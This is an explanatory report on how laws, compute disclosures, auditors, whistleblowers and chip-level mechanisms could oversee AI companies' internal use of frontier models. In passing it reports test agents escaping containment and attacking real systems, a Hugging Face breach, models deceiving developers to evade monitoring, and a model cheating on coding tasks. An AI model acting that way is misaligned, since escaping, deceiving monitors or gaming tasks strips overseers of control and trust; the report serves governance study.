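Suppose two researchers test a new model on old programming problems whose answers they already know, then throw the outputs away. A month later, twenty engineers let it fix real bugs. They are still judging the model, but its fixes go into the company's software. By the third month, hundreds of employees use it every day, and projects would miss their deadlines if someone switched it off. Nobody ever decided to deploy it. Kwon and Casper describe this kind of drift as happening "without a moment that clearly constitutes 'deployment.'"

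A limited release is easier to date because another organization gets access and usually signs a contract. But it may not legally count as deployment. California's definition excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so an outside laboratory can be testing a model that its developer has not deployed under that definition.

Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to draw a line. A regulator could look at function, and ask whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. That is close to what matters, but the regulator would depend on the company's own answers. The alternative is a mechanical threshold, such as a limit on the total inference a model may perform before its developer has to comply with the rules. A rough formula for inference is

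inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

For a model with 400 billion parameters, a limit of 10²³ operations would allow about 125 billion tokens. If a thousand employees and their agents each process 10 million tokens a day, they reach the limit in less than two weeks. At the same rate, the two researchers with their old problems would need 17 years. The drifting model would cross the threshold whatever the company called it. Some very large automated tests would cross it too, but an agent that did something dangerous with few tokens would stay below it.

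### How internal models differ from those on sale

Internal use produces none of the signals that a public product does, and developers have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most valuable work an AI company could automate is that of its own researchers. A company that did this well might earn more by keeping the model to itself than by selling access, since competitors could also use a public model. Safe Superintelligence has said that it plans no product before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If it keeps to that plan, its earlier models will never produce a market signal.

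The safeguards may also be weaker. Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often reduce what a model can do, and that a company whose users are all employees has less of a reputation to protect. The company may discover a model's dangerous abilities while using it for work. They call much of this speculative because so little is public. In at least one case, a company was cautious: OpenAI kept Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in-house for over a year and used some of that time to study safeguards.

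Internal models can have broader permissions, and some may be allowed to change the code that trains or monitors their successors. Employees may also be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, which customers normally can't do.

Internal models can also change faster. Companies sell numbered versions because customers want a product that works the same way next month, but internal models don't face that constraint. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change may look minor, but by March the January assessment no longer describes the system. Staff can also copy an assessed model into several variants that then develop separately.

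### The jurisdiction circle

A regulator normally establishes that the law applies to a company's activity, then demands information, judges whether the company complies, and punishes it if it doesn't. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use of AI disrupts the first step. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as the model's training compute, its abilities and what staff use it for, but the regulator often has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

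The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill, would let regulators request code, data and weights. It would enforce those requests by banning the deployment of non-compliant systems, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover internal use. A company could run a powerful model internally for years in breach of the bill, and regulators might find out only if an employee told them or the company released the model.

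This circular problem is worst for companies that regulators have never heard of. Regulators already know of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and estimates of data center capacity could point them to others able to train a large model. For a well-known developer, they lack information about which models its staff are using and for what. A regulator can also ask for information without waiting for proof. According to MLex (2026), the European Commission's first step under its new powers was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. A company can still reply that the law doesn't cover what it does internally, and that argument has some support in Europe.

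### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The act treats models differently from systems, which are models with further components, such as a user interface. The rules on systems apply once a developer places one on the market or puts it into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use." This seems to cover a company's internal tools. But for models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, so a developer might argue that the act does not cover a model it never sells.

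Recital 97 of the EU AI Act weakens this argument. This paragraph of the preamble covers models that a developer builds into its own products, and it applies even if the developer puts the resulting system into service without selling it. Because employees rarely use a model without an interface and tools, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that the act probably covers most internal use at leading developers. Kwon and Casper agree, but they rely on the same legal analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support.

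Recital 97 also contains an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's public chatbot would probably not qualify, while one that only plans future experiments might. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, which suggests that the exception doesn't apply to the largest models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats essential internal processes similarly, but notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

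Two exemptions for research complicate matters further:

- **Article 2(6)** exempts AI that a developer built and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development."
- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a developer places the AI on the market or puts it into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

Apollo Research reads the research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act narrowly. It borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled, laboratory-scale work that isn't aimed at developing a product. On that reading, a model built to simulate how a fruit fly walks would be exempt, but a model that helps build the next commercial chatbot would not. Recital 25 supports this, since it keeps "any other AI system" used for research within the rules. Apollo Research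 accepts that the question is open and the Commission could define science more broadly.

Apollo Research argues that the act could reach an American developer if its staff in Europe use the internal system, or if people in Europe use what the system produces. If a company kept both the model and its outputs in California, the EU would have little basis for applying the act.

The summer's hacking incidents turned these questions into a dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the agents got out, which looks like an activity Article 2(8) exempts. But the agents then attacked real systems, which no longer looks like a contained test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the act should not become "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. The Commission told MLex that internal use,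 including this kind of testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German lawmaker who helped negotiate the act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty," and said the act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

Constantin reports that the Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests in October, after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. The requests covered, among other topics, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. On December 6, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that a decision on formal proceedings could slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal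 research. If the Commission adopts that theory and the courts accept it, the research exemption will protect much less internal work than developers might have hoped.

Even if the Commission wins, it might not routinely receive much information. Under the code of practice that accompanies the act, developers must provide a detailed report on a model's abilities when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper find that regulators would mainly receive reports of serious incidents and the developer's safety framework, which the code describes as "high-level."

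### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally." The law doesn't define "extensively," so for now each company can choose its own measure, such as the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results.

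Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, though they may propose "another reasonable schedule." They submit the summaries through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so journalists can't obtain them. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state receives only summaries, not the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper note that the law gives it no independent way to check the summaries.

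A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must say whether internal use was involved. But the definition of an incident is narrow, and covers only these cases:

1. Someone gains access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
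3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

California's law might not require the company to report the Hugging Face breach, even though the agent's escape was among the most alarming events of the year. No public account describes deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so the company would have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

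Lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU can fine the same company up to 3 percent, or 15 times as much.

New York's RAISE Act will add a register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments bring the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Kwon and Casper examined the act in January and found the same undefined term "extensively" and the same quarterly summaries as in California's law, but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

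According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This partly solves the circular jurisdiction problem, because the regulator will have a list of companies to question. However, the list won't show which models each company uses internally, and a developer with no operations in New York may not appear on it. The department can also write detailed rules, which could define "extensively".

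The table applies these laws to the drifting model, assuming that it exceeds their compute thresholds and that its developer has staff in Europe and New York. No court has ruled on any of these questions, so the answers are only a plausible reading.

| Stage | EU | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers test it on old problems | Probably exempt as testing | Internal use, but not extensive |
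| Twenty engineers use it to fix real bugs | Arguably in service for own use | Unclear whether extensive |
| Hundreds of employees rely on it daily | Probably covered, unless its sole purpose is scientific research | Probably extensive, though the developer makes the first judgment |

### What companies reveal about themselves

Anyone without access to these confidential filings has to work from what companies choose to publish. Their best-known claims concern code. In 2024, Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and later that year Amodei said it wrote about 90 percent of Anthropic's. A share like this is hard to interpret, because

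total code ÷ code written by people = 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share)

If AI writes 90 percent of Anthropic's code, the total is ten times what its engineers write. The engineers might be writing as much as before while the company produces ten times as much code, or a tenth as much while the total stays the same. The company's research would be moving at very different speeds in these two cases, but the share would be 90 percent in both. The share also gives trivial and important lines equal weight.

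In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, the agents completed 46 percent of these tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

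These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's researchers depend on agents and that the agents improved quickly, but weaker evidence of how much research the agents could do alone. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, agents would complete all five about 2 percent of the time. At March's rate they would have done so about 0.06 percent of the time, so a doubling on single tasks can mean a 32-fold improvement on longer projects. In practice, people step in and correct mistakes. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, so the true improvement was larger than it looks if they gave the agents harder work in October than in March, and smaller if they had learned to avoid tasks the agents did badly.

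The spending figure gives a rough minimum for internal use. At least half of researchers are at or above the median, so for every thousand researchers OpenAI was using at least $1.2 million worth of AI a day at list prices. The figure doesn't give a maximum, because a few teams running large groups of agents could use far more than everyone else combined. It is also difficult to convert into a number of chips, because OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

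Securities filings should be more reliable than interviews, because a company can face legal action if it misleads investors. In November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, to report that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so an investor learns more about Anthropic's expectations than about its present use of AI. The evaluator METR has studied that use with access to internal data that other outsiders don't have.

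Hiring is a poorer guide to how much a company has automated. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said it would hire no software engineers in 2025 because AI had made its existing ones more productive. But a company might also stop hiring to save money, and one that sells AI benefits from giving AI as the reason. An AI developer could also hire more researchers as it automates, if each of them can now direct more experiments.

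A model's release date lets outsiders measure how long its developer had it before the public did. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, longer than Anthropic used Mythos internally before launching Fable 5. It seems safe to assume that a leading developer's staff often have a model several months ahead of the one on sale. But outsiders normally learn the length of the delay only after the release, when it is too late to do anything about it. A long delay also doesn't prove heavy internal use, since the company may have spent the time on safety testing.

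From these signs, a careful outsider could say in December 2026 that OpenAI's researchers use agents every day, that the agents can finish many tasks that take a few hours, and that leading developers probably have better models than they sell. The outsider could not say how many copies are running, what share of the company's chips they use, or whether they can start a training run without approval, though a limit on internal use would probably concern those details.

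A government cap on internal use could also lead companies to disclose less about it. OpenAI and Anthropic can publish figures on how much work their models do because the work is mostly legal and the figures impress investors and recruits. Under a cap, the same figures could become evidence of a violation, and a company near the limit would have good reason to stop publishing them.

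## Disclosures, auditors and whistleblowers as a view of internal use

OpenAI has published how much its median researcher spends on AI each day, but not what share of its chips is used for research. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed a fuller account in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each leading developer would publish a *compute allocation disclosure*, a breakdown of how it had used all its chips, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

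### From job logs to percentages

The company starts by logging every workload. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. It also records which agent, if any, started the job and which jobs or agents the job launched, so an inspector could trace an unapproved training run back to its source. For inference, the log records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes a transcript unless the customer's terms forbid keeping one.

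The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. An hour on one of the Abilene chips would count as about 2.54 H100-hours. The choice of ratio matters if a company does research on its newest chips and serves customers on older ones, so the disclosure would include the ratios.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads. Dean and Larsen count a job as *capabilities* work if it helps make the company's models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experimenting with algorithms, generating training data, training models and running the internal inference that supports these activities. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle, for example in new racks it had not yet switched on.

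The middle column below shows their illustrative company without a limit. The right-hand column, from Dean and Larsen's announcement of the proposal, shows the same company under a 20 percent cap.

| Use of compute | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
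| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap applies to the first two rows together, which fall from 66 percent to 20. A company with a million H100-equivalents would have to move 460,000 to other work: 320,000 to customers, 70,000 to safeguards and 70,000 to non-capabilities research. The cap would cost the company less than a shutdown, because all its chips would keep running and it could earn more from customers than before.

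But a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research doesn't cap the amount. If the company's total compute grew 3.3-fold, 20 percent of the new total would equal 66 percent of the old one, and the company could do as much capabilities research as before the cap. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up something more durable. IFP has also proposed moving resources out of dangerous kinds of automated research, but only once the research passes a threshold set in advance.

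### Why other limits might need the same accounts

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs these accounts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every such rule must be able to restrict something that goes into AI research. Even a rule that only requires safeguards has to stop a company's training runs while the safeguards are missing.
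2. A company can break any such restriction on chips that nobody is monitoring effectively.
3. The regulator therefore has to know that the chips it can see did what the company says, and that the company isn't using others.

A delay before internal use is a limit that isn't defined in terms of compute. The AI Futures Project's earlier post, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months before. If a model finished training on March 1, the company could sell it in April, but its researchers could not use it for AI research until December.

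To verify this, an auditor would have to search the internal workloads for the restricted model and check that no jobs labeled as customer use came from the company's own staff. The auditor would also have to decide which tasks count as AI research. Debugging a training script would count and drafting an email wouldn't, but many tasks fall in between. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. The audit fails if the company has a cluster the auditor doesn't know about, so verifying a rule about timing also requires a full inventory of chips.

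Lifland's claim is convincing for partial limits, where permitted and forbidden work run on the same machines, but less so for a complete pause. If a company may only serve customers, any training run is a breach, and many employees would know about a large one. The AI Futures Project's earlier post suggests that interviews with legally protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if penalties were harsh, though the project prefers auditors with extensive access. Lifland's claim does not apply to limits on public release, because customers can see a release for themselves.

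One reason to accept the extra work of auditing research is that a limit on training runs alone lets research continue. Lifland warns that unused algorithmic improvements would then pile up and could cause a sudden jump in capability when training runs resumed. In the meantime, other developers might steal those improvements.

### What the accounts could miss

An auditor can check for hidden compute by comparing the company's declared total with its rental contracts and with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes one such estimate, which converts annual figures for OpenAI's power into numbers of chips, using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. This method should detect a company that declared only half its chips, but probably not one that left out a tenth, because Epoch's power estimates for single sites can be off by a factor of 1.4.

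A developer could obey a limit on its own models and pay for a rival's public model to do the research instead. The work would run on the rival's chips and look like ordinary customer use. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen also propose that each disclosure state explicitly that the company isn't using outside compute to get around the cap. An auditor could check that statement against the company's purchases, but a rule covering every large developer would work better, because the seller's auditor could then see who was buying the research.

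**The line between safety and capabilities.** Suppose a team works out why a model cheats on programming tasks and trains it to stop. The model is now both safer and better at programming. Dean and Larsen's definition counts the whole project as capabilities work, which closes a loophole but makes some safety research compete with other capabilities work under the cap. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator, who knows less than the company, could separate them.

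The AI Futures Project would have companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that labeled capabilities work as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. However, researchers may avoid using the company's best models and code in experiments that they have to publish. Publication would also give any capabilities progress to developers in countries without a limit. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a small requirement, such as 5 percent of compute, and raising it to perhaps 25 percent if the published work turns out to be mostly about safety.

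Dean and Larsen's disclosure would include a milder version, with short descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction *f* of that compute was really capabilities work, then

chance that the sample includes at least one mislabeled project = 1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

This comes to 96 percent for *f* = 10 percent and 45 percent for *f* = 2 percent. But somebody would still have to recognize the project from the company's own description of it.

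### How good is a six percent error?

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could withstand a company determined to cheat, and a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. The estimate is based on their analysis of how companies might evade the rules and how auditors could respond, not on a trial. They say they published quickly because of the urgency, and that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

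Whether 6 percent is good enough depends on the limit. If the 6 percent means six percentage points of total compute, a company that declared 20 percent under a 20 percent cap might be using 26 percent for capabilities work. That is nearly a third more than the cap allows, but still far below the 66 percent the company would use without a cap, so the cap would still have slowed it considerably.

The same error would be much more serious for a ban on large training runs. Six percent of a million H100-equivalents is 60,000. Running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, those chips would perform nearly 2 × 10²⁶ operations, almost twice California's threshold. An auditor could confirm that a company had broadly shifted its chips to customers and still miss a frontier training run.

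### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on what outsiders can learn from inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which is harder to measure than chip-hours. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29, and that they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

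METR saw the amount of compute used for different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

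Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

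METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. By that guess, if the pace doubled with AI, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without it. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The interviews and surveys also show that research speed is much harder to measure than the number of chips. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

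### What Anthropic held back

Readers can check little of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said the details "could accelerate other AI developers." That is plausible, since other developers could use a description of what speeds up research. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow further progress, which policymakers would presumably like to see.

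Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Even so, the access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reporting. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

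The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public wording was more reassuring than the private report, though not false, and outsiders had no way of knowing about the difference until METR compared the two.

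METR's reviews have varied in their terms and results. In May, METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." Another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication but did not. An evaluator who reads only the company's report can find bad arguments and miscounted answers, but is much less likely to discover what the report omits.

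### Auditors by the end of the year

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, and aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day.

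The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The listed commitments also don't mention how the companies divide their compute, so a company could meet every deadline without disclosing what share of its chips it uses for research.

California's SB 53 is a law rather than a promise, but it has a similar gap in verification. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The government's half is less developed, since the state can't independently check the summaries it receives on internal use. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, make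 sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

### Who audits, and how freely

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's conditions for auditors, which include expertise in testing leading models and owning no Anthropic shares. Anthropic has begun to give METR staff employee-like access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

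Working alongside the staff helps auditors understand what they see. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that auditors who receive a million documents can do no more than auditors who receive none. He says they mainly need access to people. But he worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rotating the auditors would reduce this danger, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

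Redaction is also disputed. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Edwards replies that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial. One way to reduce the conflict would be to give a government agency the full version and the public the redacted one. This would protect trade secrets from competitors, but foreign governments would hardly be satisfied.

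There may also be too few auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. METR's assessment of one question at one company took eleven weeks, during which a company reporting every two weeks would have published five disclosures. Auditing disclosures at that pace would take a permanent team at each developer, probably with software to do most of the matching.

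Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to say whether a model is safe, but less of one for compute disclosures. If a company says "We used 20 percent of our chip-hours for capabilities research", any error can be stated as a number, even if people disagree about how to classify some of the projects.

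Auditors with this much access also become targets for thieves and spies. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An auditor with detailed logs from several leading developers would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

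### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Employees can reveal what a company has kept out of its logs altogether. If *k* people know about a hidden project and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, then

chance that somebody reports it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each person who knows a secret has a 5 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent with twenty people and 14 percent with three, assuming they act independently. They rarely do, since they may share the same loyalties and fears, so the real figures could be lower. The risk of exposure may still deter a company from hiding a large cluster, which takes many people to build and run. Dean and Larsen also expect that if false disclosures carried real penalties, the chief executive and board would want to check the disclosed figures themselves, in case a subordinate was deceiving them.

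Interviews are useful because employees don't have to come forward. If an inspector speaks privately to a random selection of staff, the company can't easily tell who gave the inspector a lead. The questions should be about facts, such as whether a cluster exists or who approved a training run. METR's experience, in which staff estimated their own speedup at twelvefold, suggests that staff are a poor source for quantities.

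Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who schedule jobs on the chips would be most likely to notice a false disclosure, and many of them may have to rely on general employment law. That law helps most when someone reports a crime or a regulatory breach, and breaking a voluntary promise to the White House may be neither.

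Dean and Larsen suggest that companies put the disclosures in their SB 53 safety frameworks. This would help whistleblowers, because the law forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following those frameworks, so an engineer who reported a falsified disclosure would be reporting a violation. Dean and Larsen would eventually move the disclosures to financial filings or a dedicated regulation, which could carry penalties above California's maximum of $1 million.

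Whistleblowers will probably become a less reliable check if agents take over more of the research. A training run that once needed twenty engineers might need three, and the agents' work would be visible only in the logs.

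## Whether hardware could prove what a data center is computing

An auditor who works from a company's job logs has to trust the people or software that write them. Hardware could provide a record that is harder for the company to falsify. A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a feature in an AI chip, or a device attached to one, that lets an outsider check or restrict what the chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that these mechanisms could report how much compute a job used, what data went into it and which training techniques the developer applied. They could also let auditors test a model without seeing its weights. So far, most of them exist as designs and small prototypes.

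### Four checks and six layers

Baker and colleagues begin with the two jobs of checking declared compute and looking for undeclared compute, and split each in half. A regulator would have to confirm that:

1. the declared models and outputs came from the jobs that the developer reported;
2. those models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires;
3. the known data centers did no other work;
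4. no hidden data centers exist.

Suppose a treaty requires every model to pass a test for weapons knowledge before wide use. A developer could submit one model for the test and run a different one, which the first check should catch. It could also run the untested model as a side job in a known data center, or in a secret one.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three are technical and use security features in the chips, taps on the network, and analog sensors such as power meters. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. A full version of a technical layer would presumably have to cover every large stock of chips, because a meter in one building can't detect chips in another.

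Using several layers of verification helps because a cheater must defeat them all. If three layers each had an independent 30 percent chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. The chance would be higher if the layers could fail together, for example because a bribed guard had access to both the taps and the meters.

| Technical layer | What it records | What the regulator has to trust | Can it be added to existing chips? |
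|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The software and model a chip loads | The chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever holds the keys | Only if the chip already has secure features |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of the building | The taps and the computers that analyze the data | Yes, but the strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
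| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | The sensors and a separate cluster for rerunning jobs | Yes |

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the human layers could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research had progressed substantially.

### Features inside the chip

Many chips already have some of the necessary features, because cloud customers want protection from hackers. *Secure boot* blocks software that lacks a valid digital signature. *Confidential computing* keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory and stops the machine's operator from reading or changing it. The chip can also sign a statement listing the software it has loaded, the attestation Nvidia uses in its location tool. A regulator who trusts the signature can check that the expected model is running and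 that nobody has altered the code.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending this from single components to a whole building. The operator would link the signed statements to tamper-evident cameras and logs of who entered, and let outsiders check the result.

A chip's signature is only as trustworthy as the company behind it. A Chinese inspector who suspects that Nvidia cooperates with Washington has little reason to believe a statement signed by an Nvidia chip. The precedent from nuclear arms control is discouraging. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. Yet in decades of talks, the two governments never agreed on a chip design that both could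 trust.

The other weakness is that the suspect owns the building and can open the machines, whereas cloud security mostly assumes that the attacker is far away. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, reports that confidential computing typically offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which may extract secrets or bypass the safeguards. Sealed enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering would help. Current versions are also impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

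### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Because that data includes trade secrets and customers' conversations, most designs give the regulator only a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, but changing a single letter of the data changes the hash.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how two rival states could use this:

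1. The taps calculate hashes of all the traffic and send them to the regulator.
2. The developer stores the traffic itself.
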